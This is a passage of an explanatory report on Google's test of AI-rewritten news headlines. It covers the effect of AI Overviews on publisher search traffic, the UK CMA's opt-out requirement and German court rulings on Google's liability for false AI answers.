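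Clicks would be easy to measure. Google would also need to record how often people returned to the results within a few seconds, which often means that the page was not what they expected. Then it would ask a random sample of people in each group, including those who had not clicked, what they thought the article reported, who they thought had written the title, and how much they trusted the outlet. Independent editors could rate the accuracy of each AI title without knowing how many clicks it had received.

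The trial could be small by Google's standards. Detecting a fall in click-through rate from 5.0% to 4.5% would take about 30,000 impressions in each group, or somewhat more because one person's searches tend to be similar. If 60% of people in one group trusted an outlet and 57% in the other did, detecting the difference would take about 4,200 survey answers from each group.

Google has run and published a comparable experiment when it wanted to make a point. *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025) reported that Google had removed European news from the results of 1% of users in eight EU countries and found no change in its advertising revenue from Search. The result favored Google's position in its copyright negotiations with publishers at the time.

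*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes a Washington Post trial of an AI search tool on its own site. The newspaper randomly assigned 37,561 readers by browser cookie, and 10,922 of them saw AI answers above the usual results. The share who saw AI answers varied from day to day, and the two groups differed slightly even before they searched, so the researchers had to adjust for this. Days differ greatly on a news site because a big story changes both who visits and what they look for. Google should therefore keep the share in each group constant throughout any trial of rewritten headlines.

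Outsiders could do part of the work if Google refused. Researchers writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, ran an experiment on Google's AI answers and found that the answers did not measurably improve how people rated their searches. A similar team could show volunteers copies of real results pages with either the publishers' headlines or AI-written ones, then ask what they had learned and whom they trusted. The team would have to generate the AI headlines itself because Google has not released the ones it used.

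## The fall in search traffic that publishers were already facing

Publishers had been losing visits from Google for more than a year when they learned of the headline test. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), published on 17 March 2026, three days before The Verge's report, cited data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Many publishers blamed the AI-written answers that Google now places above its links. Google was now also rewriting the headlines that publishers used to attract the remaining readers.

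### How AI answers changed the exchange

For about two decades, publishers let Google index their articles and Google sent them visitors in return, a relationship ProMarket called symbiotic. It depends on people clicking through to publishers' sites, where they see advertisements and sometimes subscribe. Visitors who arrive through a link on another site are known as referral traffic.

AI Overviews, which Google introduced across the US in May 2024, often make a click unnecessary. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), Google first checks whether an AI answer would add anything to the usual results and whether its systems can produce a good one. If so, it retrieves relevant pages, and a version of its Gemini model combines them into a short answer with links to its sources. Almost 30% of the websites cited in these answers did not appear on the first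 page of ordinary results for the same search.

Suppose someone asks Google when the swimming pool in Eastmere will close. They would once have clicked on the Eastmere Courier's story to find the date. Now an Overview can give the date at the top of the page, and few people need its link to the Courier, which still paid a reporter to attend the council meeting.

AI Mode gives longer answers and takes follow-up questions. According to PPC Land, Google began testing it in March 2025, opened it to all US users that May and expanded it to more than 40 countries in October. By May 2026 it had over a billion monthly users, according to 9to5Google's *Google gets 'intelligent' Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more*.

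On 19 May 2026 Google also redesigned its search box, calling the change the biggest upgrade in over 25 years. The box expands as people type and accepts images, files, videos and browser tabs. It suggests longer, more detailed questions, which VentureBeat described as coaching people toward the searches that AI Mode handles best. Google was merging Overviews and AI Mode at the same time.

The new box could increase the number of AI answers even if Google didn't change its rules for showing them. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. Critics quoted by NPR (2026) feared "Google Zero", a future in which AI answers end all visits from search. Google has since promised more prominent links in its answers, but Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not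 All Reach The Web*, noted that some of the links don't lead to outside sites.

News may be less exposed to Overviews than other subjects. Only 13.7% of all trending searches produced one, and the rate was lower for politically sensitive topics. Google says it also limits Overviews on fast-changing topics. Overviews can therefore probably replace a newspaper's explainers, reviews and health advice more easily than its report of last night's council vote.

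### How often the answers are wrong

Most AI Overviews are accurate, but their sources often don't fully support them. The AI start-up Oumi tested 4,326 searches on behalf of the New York Times, whose article also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the share of accurate answers rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches. Google has released newer models since February, so these rates may be out of date.

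Xu and colleagues checked individual claims instead of whole answers. They found that 4.1% of claims conflicted with the cited pages and that the pages did not address another 7.0%. The combined 11% could be consistent with Oumi's 56%, which counts whole answers. If an answer makes seven claims and each has an 11% chance of lacking support, there is a 56% chance that at least one does.

A publisher's headline can help a reader catch such an error. The Times described a man in Toronto who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the Overview, there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, but a Daily Mail article directly below it was headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death". If Google had shortened that headline to "Hulk Hogan mystery", the man would have had less reason to doubt the answer.

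### What the traffic figures measure

Chartbeat's most quoted numbers come from two different comparisons. The 34% fall is for Google Search alone over one year. Over two years, small publishers, with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, lost 60% of their referrals from all traditional search engines, while the largest lost 22%.

*Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) collects other figures from narrower groups, including a survey by the trade body Digital Content Next and an estimate for the New York Times by the web analytics company Similarweb.

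| Source | Period | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat | December 2024 to December 2025 | Page views from Google Search | Down 34% |
| Chartbeat | December 2024 to December 2025 | Page views from Google Discover | Down 15% |
| Chartbeat | Two years | Referrals from traditional search engines | Down 60% (small), 47% (medium) and 22% (large publishers) |
| Digital Content Next | Eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier | Google Search referrals to member publishers | Median down 10% |
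| Similarweb | Three years | Google search's share of New York Times traffic | From 44% to 35.5% |

The New York Times figure is a share, so it would fall if the paper gained readers from elsewhere, even if Google sent as many as before. Figures for some other large sites are easier to interpret because they measure search traffic directly. According to the marketing blog Neil Patel, Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between 2022 and 2025, and HuffPost lost half of its search referrals. Both declines began before AI Overviews existed, so Overviews can't fully explain either.

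DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that AI Overviews had cut click-through rates by as much as 89%. That figure is the worst case in its data, and the company was asking the regulator to act. It doesn't mean the Daily Mail lost 89% of its visits from Google.

Some earlier evidence suggested that search traffic was not falling. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* described data on 565 British and American news sites in which search had remained a stable share of their traffic. But the data counted Discover as search, so growth in Discover could hide a loss in search itself. The share would also stay the same if search and all other traffic fell at the same rate.

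Total traffic fell much less than search traffic. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considered normal for a year with fewer elections. Readers who came directly, or through email and apps, offset part of the loss from search. This is some comfort to newspapers with many subscribers, but much less to small sites that get most of their readers from Google.

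### Separating AI answers from other causes

A fall in traffic over time can have many causes. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and repeated the comparison with French. AI Overviews appeared by default in the US from May 2024, but not in Germany or France until 2025.

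Average monthly search visits to an English article fell 15.7%, from 4,222 before the launch to 3,559 in the rest of 2024. Visits to the German versions also fell, by 10.8%, although few of their readers had Overviews, which suggests that Overviews caused only part of the English drop. The study estimates that Overviews reduced visits to the English articles by 5.45% relative to the German versions, or 4.82% relative to the French. An earlier version of the study put the effect at about 15%, which other papers still quote.

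Even the revised estimate is about 100 million lost visits a month. It understates the effect of seeing an Overview, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US and most US searches did not produce one.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, compared searches with and without an Overview to isolate its effect. It used the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session 26% of the time after seeing a page with an Overview, compared with 16% after a page without one.

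Some of this gap probably comes from the kinds of searches that produce Overviews. A person who asks how many ounces are in a pound is likely to get an Overview and would not have read an article anyway. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues accounted for each search's length and phrasing and for differences between users, but these factors only roughly indicate what a person wanted. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, weeks after the original searches, so their records may not always match what people saw.

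The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment that Agarwal and Sen describe in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for one group, and it removed every Overview for another group and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

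Overviews came up in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw them made 0.38 clicks on outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose Overviews were hidden, so Overviews reduced clicks by 38%. With Overviews, 72% of these searches ended without such a click, compared with 54% when they were hidden. The two groups behaved almost identically in searches that would not have produced an Overview, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

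The loss came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page. When one appeared lower down, people clicked about as often as they did without it. Clicks fell most for the highest-ranked result, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. This roughly agrees with Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), which estimated that an Overview lowers the top page's click-through rate by 58%, up from 34.5% in its previous analysis. Ahrefs compared actual click rates with forecast rates, so its estimate depends on the forecast.

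Agarwal and Sen's result also allows a rough estimate of the total loss. If Overviews cut clicks by 38% in 42% of searches and have no effect on the rest, people click about 16% less across all searches. That is less than half of Chartbeat's 34%, and some of the effect came before the year Chartbeat measured. The comparison is loose because the experiment covered all kinds of websites and only desktop computers, but it suggests that Overviews were one large cause among several.

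### Google's case and the data behind it

Google disputes that its AI features are reducing overall traffic to websites. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), Google's head of search, wrote that Google still sent billions of clicks to websites every day and that the total was "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. Reid also wrote that the quality of clicks had risen, meaning that fewer people returned quickly to the results, but gave no figures for either trend. Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic while forums, videos and podcasts gained.

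Total clicks can stay stable while publishers lose a lot of traffic. If people searched 20% more often and clicked 16% less per search, total clicks would barely change. More of those clicks could also go to Reddit and YouTube and fewer to newspapers. The claim about quality has less support. Agarwal and Sen later measured how long people stayed on the sites they visited and how often they left immediately, and ProMarket reports no difference between the two groups.

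In July 2026 Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, said that AI features alone were sending websites billions of clicks a week. Search Engine Journal pointed out that the number came without a baseline, a denominator or a method.

Google began releasing more useful data in June that year, when it started showing site owners how often its AI features displayed their links. It added clicks on 1 December. Google also announced that half of the sites that appear daily in those features had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall, according to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026).

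A site can belong to that half and still lose readers. Suppose the Courier's link appears in 10,000 searches a month and gets 500 clicks. Google then adds an AI Overview to 4,000 of those searches. The Courier's ordinary link still gets 300 clicks from the other 6,000 searches, but only 80 from the 4,000 with Overviews. The Overviews also cite the Courier 1,000 times, bringing 60 more clicks. The Courier's monthly clicks have fallen from 500 to 440, even though its click-through rate in the AI feature is 6%, compared with about 4% overall.

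*Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026), an early check of the new data, found that the combined click-through rate across ten sites was less than half as high in AI features as in web search. In another early check, *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) reported that AI impressions had risen on every site he checked, while click-through rates had fallen on most. He warned that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced, because that depends on how many people would have clicked if the AI answer had not been there.

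### Other reasons for the fall

The German and French Wikipedia articles lost search visits without Overviews, so something else was reducing them. Chatbots are one possible cause. They account for less than 1% of publishers' page views, but that figure includes only people who click through from a chatbot. If someone asks ChatGPT about the Eastmere pool instead of searching Google, referral reports don't record the lost search visit.

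Google's ranking changes may also have contributed to the fall. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* questioned whether people had turned to forums and videos on their own, since Google had made Reddit much more visible and owns YouTube. Demand for news also varies. People have fewer reasons to search for it in a year without a major election, which would lower visits even if Google changed nothing.

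### Why headlines in Discover mattered too

As search visits fell, many publishers came to depend more on Discover. Search Engine Journal cited an analysis of more than 400 publishers in which Discover's share of their Google traffic rose from 37% to roughly 68%.

Discover's share also rises when Search shrinks, so this increase doesn't mean that its visits nearly doubled. But Chartbeat's one-year falls of 34% for Search and 15% for Discover would lift a 37% share only to about 43%. The rest of the increase must come from a longer period, a different mix of publishers or real growth in Discover.

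Google had already made AI headlines a feature of Discover when the Search test became public. If it did the same in Search, publishers would lose control of their headlines in both of their main sources of Google traffic. This helps explain why a test that Google called small and narrow drew such a strong reaction.

### Whether rewritten headlines caused any of the losses

No study found so far connects the fall in search traffic to rewritten headlines. The timing makes a large role unlikely, because the year Chartbeat measured ended in December 2025 and The Verge's staff noticed the new titles in the few months before March 2026. Rewritten headlines also could not explain the difference in clicks between the two groups in the randomised experiment, because any headline test would have affected both groups about equally.

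A bad headline loses a publisher fewer clicks when its search traffic has already fallen. If a headline puts off a fifth of readers, the Courier loses 100 visits when its link would otherwise get 500, but only 16 when an AI Overview has already cut that number to 80. Those 16 visits may still matter more to a paper that is struggling to pay its reporters than the 100 would to a healthier one.

Agarwal and Sen may already have some of the missing evidence. Their extension recorded the titles of the results in 70,132 searches, around the time The Verge's staff were finding changed headlines. At about eight results per search, the data would include more than 500 AI-written titles even if Google had rewritten only one in a thousand. That would be too few to measure a modest effect on clicks, but enough to show what kinds of titles Google was changing and how often the new ones were misleading.

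## What Google, courts and regulators have done since

In April 2026, Google told Columbia Journalism Review that it "ran a small experiment" with titles and had no plans to roll it out. The published account doesn't include an end date, the number of affected headlines or any results. Google expected to run similar experiments, but the account includes no promise to announce them or to label rewritten titles.

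Google told The Verge in March that anything it launched after the test would not use a generative model, so it could still introduce a simpler system for rewriting headlines without contradicting its April statement.

The backlash may have influenced Google, but there is no evidence of that so far, and companies also drop experiments that produce poor results.

In the same statement, Google said that its automated systems had for many years generated "useful snippets (including titles)". By counting titles as snippets, Google made AI-written headlines sound like a familiar part of the results page. A German court faced a related question in May, when it had to decide which parts of a results page are Google's own words.

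### An opt-out from AI features

On 18 March, two days before The Verge's article, Google announced that it was developing one control that publishers wanted, a way to opt out of generative AI features in Search. It was responding to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had proposed in January to make such a control compulsory, rather than to the headline protests, which came later.

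The CMA has this power because it designated Google in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to set rules for how the company behaves. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), its final decision of 3 June, requires Google to do the following:

- let publishers withhold their content from AI answers in Search and from the training of Google's AI models, with control over AI answers down to a single page
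- explain how it uses their content, and report impressions, clicks and click-through rates in AI features separately from the rest of Search
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately in AI answers, with a clear way for users to reach them

Google opposed page-level control, telling the CMA that it would require constant crawling and could confuse users, but later confirmed that it was feasible and would take nine months. The CMA had seen no evidence that extra crawling would be necessary. Page-level control would let the Eastmere Courier keep its guide to local swimming lessons out of AI Overviews, where an answer might replace a visit, and leave its report on the council vote in.

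Some publishers doubted that opting out was a realistic option because AI Overviews are so prominent. The CMA said it would monitor the effects and, if necessary, bring forward work on further measures, which could include payment terms. It forbade Google to punish publishers for opting out by ranking or displaying their ordinary results differently, and added a rule against retaliation in other countries.

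The CMA's definition of a search AI feature may be broad enough to include rewritten headlines, although they are not among the concerns that led it to act. The definition covers features within Google's general search that depend on generative AI, "such as AI Overviews and AI Mode", and a title written by an LLM fits that description. If the CMA read it this way, the Courier could opt out of AI titles, and Google would have to report clicks on them separately. Google would also have to credit the text accurately, which is hard to do while presenting its own wording as the Courier's headline.

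Google could argue that title links are part of the traditional results, which the opt-out is not supposed to affect. The CMA does not appear to have decided whether they are. If Google launched a version without a generative model, the definition would not apply, however misleading the titles were. The rule against punishing publishers who opt out would not help much either, because Google would be rewriting every publisher's titles, whether or not they had opted out.

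The requirement protects publishers anywhere in the world, but only for results shown to users in the UK. The Verge could therefore use it for readers in the UK, though its American staff would see no change in their own searches.

The CMA also turned down several requests that resemble what the headline critics wanted. It did not require a complaints procedure for wrongly credited content, because Google might have to handle complaints about a significant share of several billion websites. It also dropped a proposal that Google publish accuracy figures for its AI answers. Google had objected that this would reveal sensitive information to competitors, and the CMA saw no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services. A publisher unhappy with an AI answer can use Google's thumbs-down button or withdraw the page, but neither option helps much with a headline the publisher has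 never seen.

According to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*, Google expected to launch parts of its new opt-out control in June. By July, Google was testing controls in Search Console. If the nine-month deadline for single-page controls ran from the CMA's decision, they would be due around March 2027.

### Links, payments and advice about AI titles

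Google took two other steps on AI answers in the autumn. In September, Search Engine Journal reported on a pilot in which Google pays for contributions to those answers. In October, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Both steps respond to the complaint that Google takes publishers' work and sends little back, but neither gives newspapers any say over their title links.

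On 1 October, Google made a smaller change that is more relevant to headlines. It added three sentences to its guidance for websites that use generative AI and changed one phrase (Rijo, 2026, *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing*). Google now explains that generative models predict a likely sequence of words and do not retrieve facts. It also says it is "critical" that people check all AI-generated content, including title elements, before publishing.

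Suppose the Courier used an LLM to write its title element and got "Council Votes to Shut Swimming Lessons", which is false. Under Google's guidance, an editor should catch the mistake before readers see it. If Google's own LLM wrote the same words for a title link, the Courier's editors would have no chance to catch it first. If the model writes different titles for different searches, Google couldn't realistically have people check them all either. It could check a sample by hand and the rest automatically, but it has not explained how it checked the titles in its test.

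The comparison is a little unfair to Google. Google's warning applies best to a model writing from what it learned in training, whereas a model that retitles a page can work from the page itself. Rijo makes a similar point about AI Overviews, but adds that access to documents doesn't remove the problem. In a Stanford study of legal research tools that looked up their sources, between 17% and 33% of answers contained invented or unsupported material. Legal research is much harder than writing a headline, so those rates can't be applied to titles, but they show why a source page alone isn't a sufficient safeguard.

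Google would probably also say that a website publishes its text, while a search engine only helps people find it. The German courts have been arguing about that distinction.

### The Munich ruling

On 20 January 2026, a search for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publishing business, together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. The overview included accusations that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps, ignored their letters and often changed its name, along with advice on how readers could protect themselves.

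Google's system had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process the email and referred them to an online form, which they used. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced a similar text.

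Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), dated 28 May, prohibited Google from repeating most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It is a preliminary injunction, so the court acted quickly on evidence it found credible, without a full trial.

The main legal question was whether Google had made the claims itself. German law distinguishes a direct infringer, whose own conduct causes the harm, from an indirect infringer, who contributes to harm someone else causes. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had treated search engines as indirect infringers. Search engines had to act only after someone told them of an obvious violation, because they could not check the whole web and people could not use the web without them.

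The Munich court decided that this protection did not cover AI Overviews. Google's system had answered the question in its own words, organized the material under its own headings and added advice. The court gave most weight to the claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could have checked its text against those pages without contacting anyone. People also didn't need AI Overviews to navigate the web, since ordinary links already help them do that.

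The judges were also concerned that some victims would have nobody to sue. The linked websites had never made the false claims, so a case against them would fail. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false statement that took some work to disprove.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court rejected this argument, citing a rule from press law. A newspaper can be liable for a statement on its front page even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. German courts have applied the same rule to short website and app teasers that make sense on their own. The judges added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

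The court weighed Google's interest in free expression against the publishers' rights, though it gave less weight to an opinion produced by an algorithm than to a person's conviction. Security Management, a trade magazine, overstated the result when it reported that AI statements had no free speech protection. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* is more careful and explains why the publishers lost on two claims. The court considered the first, an allegation about working with a debt collector, too mild for Google to have to prove it true. The second was an accusation of selling subscriptions unethically, which the court did not find in the Overviews, and it would not ban a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

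Google said that most Overviews are accurate and that the decision was "not yet final", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that the company would appeal. There seems to have been no appeal ruling by December.

### Disagreement among German courts

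Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view. A perfume company had objected to AI answers that mentioned its brands and linked to cheaper alternatives when users searched for imitation fragrances. The court called the answers a "new search result format", according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. It thought an average user would recognise the text as a summary of other websites, and that the search engine had no "decisive influence" on the content.

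The Decoder found the second point hard to believe, because the operator chooses the model, sets its instructions and designs the page. That seems right. But the two cases also differed in ways that would matter under either court's approach. The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, and the AI had apparently summarised its sources fairly accurately. In the Munich case, the AI had invented a connection between companies.

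*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach. Search engines have always arranged information automatically, and the firm questions whether putting that information into sentences should be enough to make the operator its author. It also warns that broader liability could lead search companies to remove too much. This is a reasonable objection to the part of the Munich judgment about style and structure, but it is much less convincing when the AI makes a claim found in none of its sources.

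*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that on 24 September a court in Aachen relied on the Munich reasoning to prohibit Google from repeating false answers about a doctor in AI Mode. The system had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him. He wrote to Google the day he learned of it, and Google declined to act. The judges noted that Google could have checked the answer by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. They also relied on his having notified Google twice, so the order doesn't show that Google would be liable before anyone complains.

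In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) argues that German courts are converging on liability, citing the Munich decision and earlier ones from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. He leaves out Berlin, and the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, dismissing the case because the AI summary was not false. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle some of the disagreement. But that case concerns unfair competition, so the ruling may not settle liability when AI damages someone's reputation.

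### Whether the Munich reasoning would cover a headline

These decisions were about AI answers and chatbots, not title links. Extending the Munich reasoning to headlines requires a legal argument, and another court could reject any step of it.

Suppose Eastmere were in Germany and the Courier reported that "the council leader took the £2m repair bill to a vote". An LLM shortening this for a title link might write "Eastmere council leader took £2m", which uses only words from the page but reads as an accusation of theft.

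Most of the Munich court's reasons apply to this title at least as well as to an AI Overview. The article doesn't contain the accusation, and Google could have found that out by checking one page. The leader would have a poor case against the Courier, which never made the accusation, so without a claim against Google the leader might have no remedy. Google couldn't argue that people need its title to find the story, because the Courier had supplied one. That argument would be stronger for a page with no title. The rule about front pages seems to fit especially well, since people read a title link before the article and often instead of it.

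Google's best defence is that the title doesn't look like Google's own statement. Under the Federal Court of Justice's test, a search engine adopts other people's content if a reasonable average user would think the search engine had visibly taken responsibility for it. An AI Overview has a heading that identifies it as AI, but an unlabelled title looks like the Courier's headline, so the average user would hold the Courier responsible.

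It would be odd if Google could reduce its liability by not revealing that it wrote the title. A court could avoid this by holding that the adoption test doesn't apply, because the test is for content that someone else wrote, and nobody at the Courier wrote that the leader took £2m. Google would then be liable because its system produced the false statement, regardless of who readers thought had written it. The Berlin reasoning wouldn't help Google much, because it depends on users being able to tell that they are reading a summary.

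Google might also point out that the Munich judges contrasted AI Overviews with links and snippets, and that Google classed titles as snippets in April. This argument works for a title that Google has only shortened, because it is still mostly the publisher's statement. The argument is weaker for a new sentence, because the court objected to claims that Google's system had added, and the system has still added them if Google calls the sentence a snippet.

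Even if a court accepted all this, few of the headlines publishers complained about would lead to a successful claim. The plaintiffs in Munich could sue because the Overviews named them and damaged their reputations. The table shows whether two titles from Search, one from Discover and the invented example meet that condition.

| Headline | Source of the wording | Damaging claim about someone identifiable? | Likely result |
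|---|---|---|---|
| 'Cheat on everything' AI tool | The Verge's headline, cut short | No | No claim |
| Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again | The Verge's subheading, rearranged by an LLM | Gentle mockery at most | No claim |
| US reverses foreign drone ban | Google's AI | False, but harms nobody it names | Probably no claim |
| Eastmere council leader took £2m | The Courier's text, rearranged by an LLM | Yes | Strong claim |

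The Munich ruling would also be hard to use against the Cluely title. Hollister complained that the title sounded almost like an endorsement, but that is a conclusion readers might draw, and the court refused to ban a conclusion of that kind. Its reasoning therefore offers little protection against headlines that mislead by omission, which was the main fault in the two known Search titles.

A newspaper might have its own claim, because German law protects a company's business reputation. The Courier could argue that Google had falsely presented it as the publisher of an accusation, and it could easily prove what its own headline said. But the Munich publishers objected to statements Google's system had generated about them, so the judgment doesn't decide whether a newspaper could succeed with a claim over words Google had attributed to it.

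Gathering proof and getting a remedy in time could be harder than winning on the law. Pfitzer advises people to save screenshots with the search terms, date and time, because AI answers change from one search to the next, but editors may never see the rewritten titles they would need to save. The Munich court also left open whether Google has to check a statement before anyone complains. If Google doesn't have to, the remedy may come too late for news. The doctor in Aachen got his order less than four weeks after learning of the false answers, which is quick for a court, but most people interested in the council vote would have read about it by then.

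### Proceedings in Brussels and the United States

The Independent Publishers Alliance filed a complaint about AI Overviews with the European Commission on 30 June 2025 over lost traffic and revenue, according to PPC Land. The Commission has also investigated Google's use of publishers' content. In July 2026, PPC Land reported that the Commission was preparing a record fine under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. The case included a concern that Google favours its own AI Overviews over other results.

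As PPC Land describes them, the complaint and the planned fine are about traffic and competition, not the wording of headlines. They could still affect headlines indirectly, since any remedy that strengthened publishers' bargaining position would make it easier for them to refuse rewritten titles. A fine for favouring AI Overviews would not strengthen that position by itself.

Two small US news publishers sued Google under antitrust law, alleging that it had monopoly power over search and had become "America's largest news publisher". According to Columbia Journalism Review, a judge dismissed the case in March 2026, the month the headline test became public. Andrew Bagley, one of the plaintiffs, objected that Google profited from reporting while publishers paid for it. That complaint is about the use of their articles, and winning would not necessarily have given them control over the headlines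 Google puts above them.
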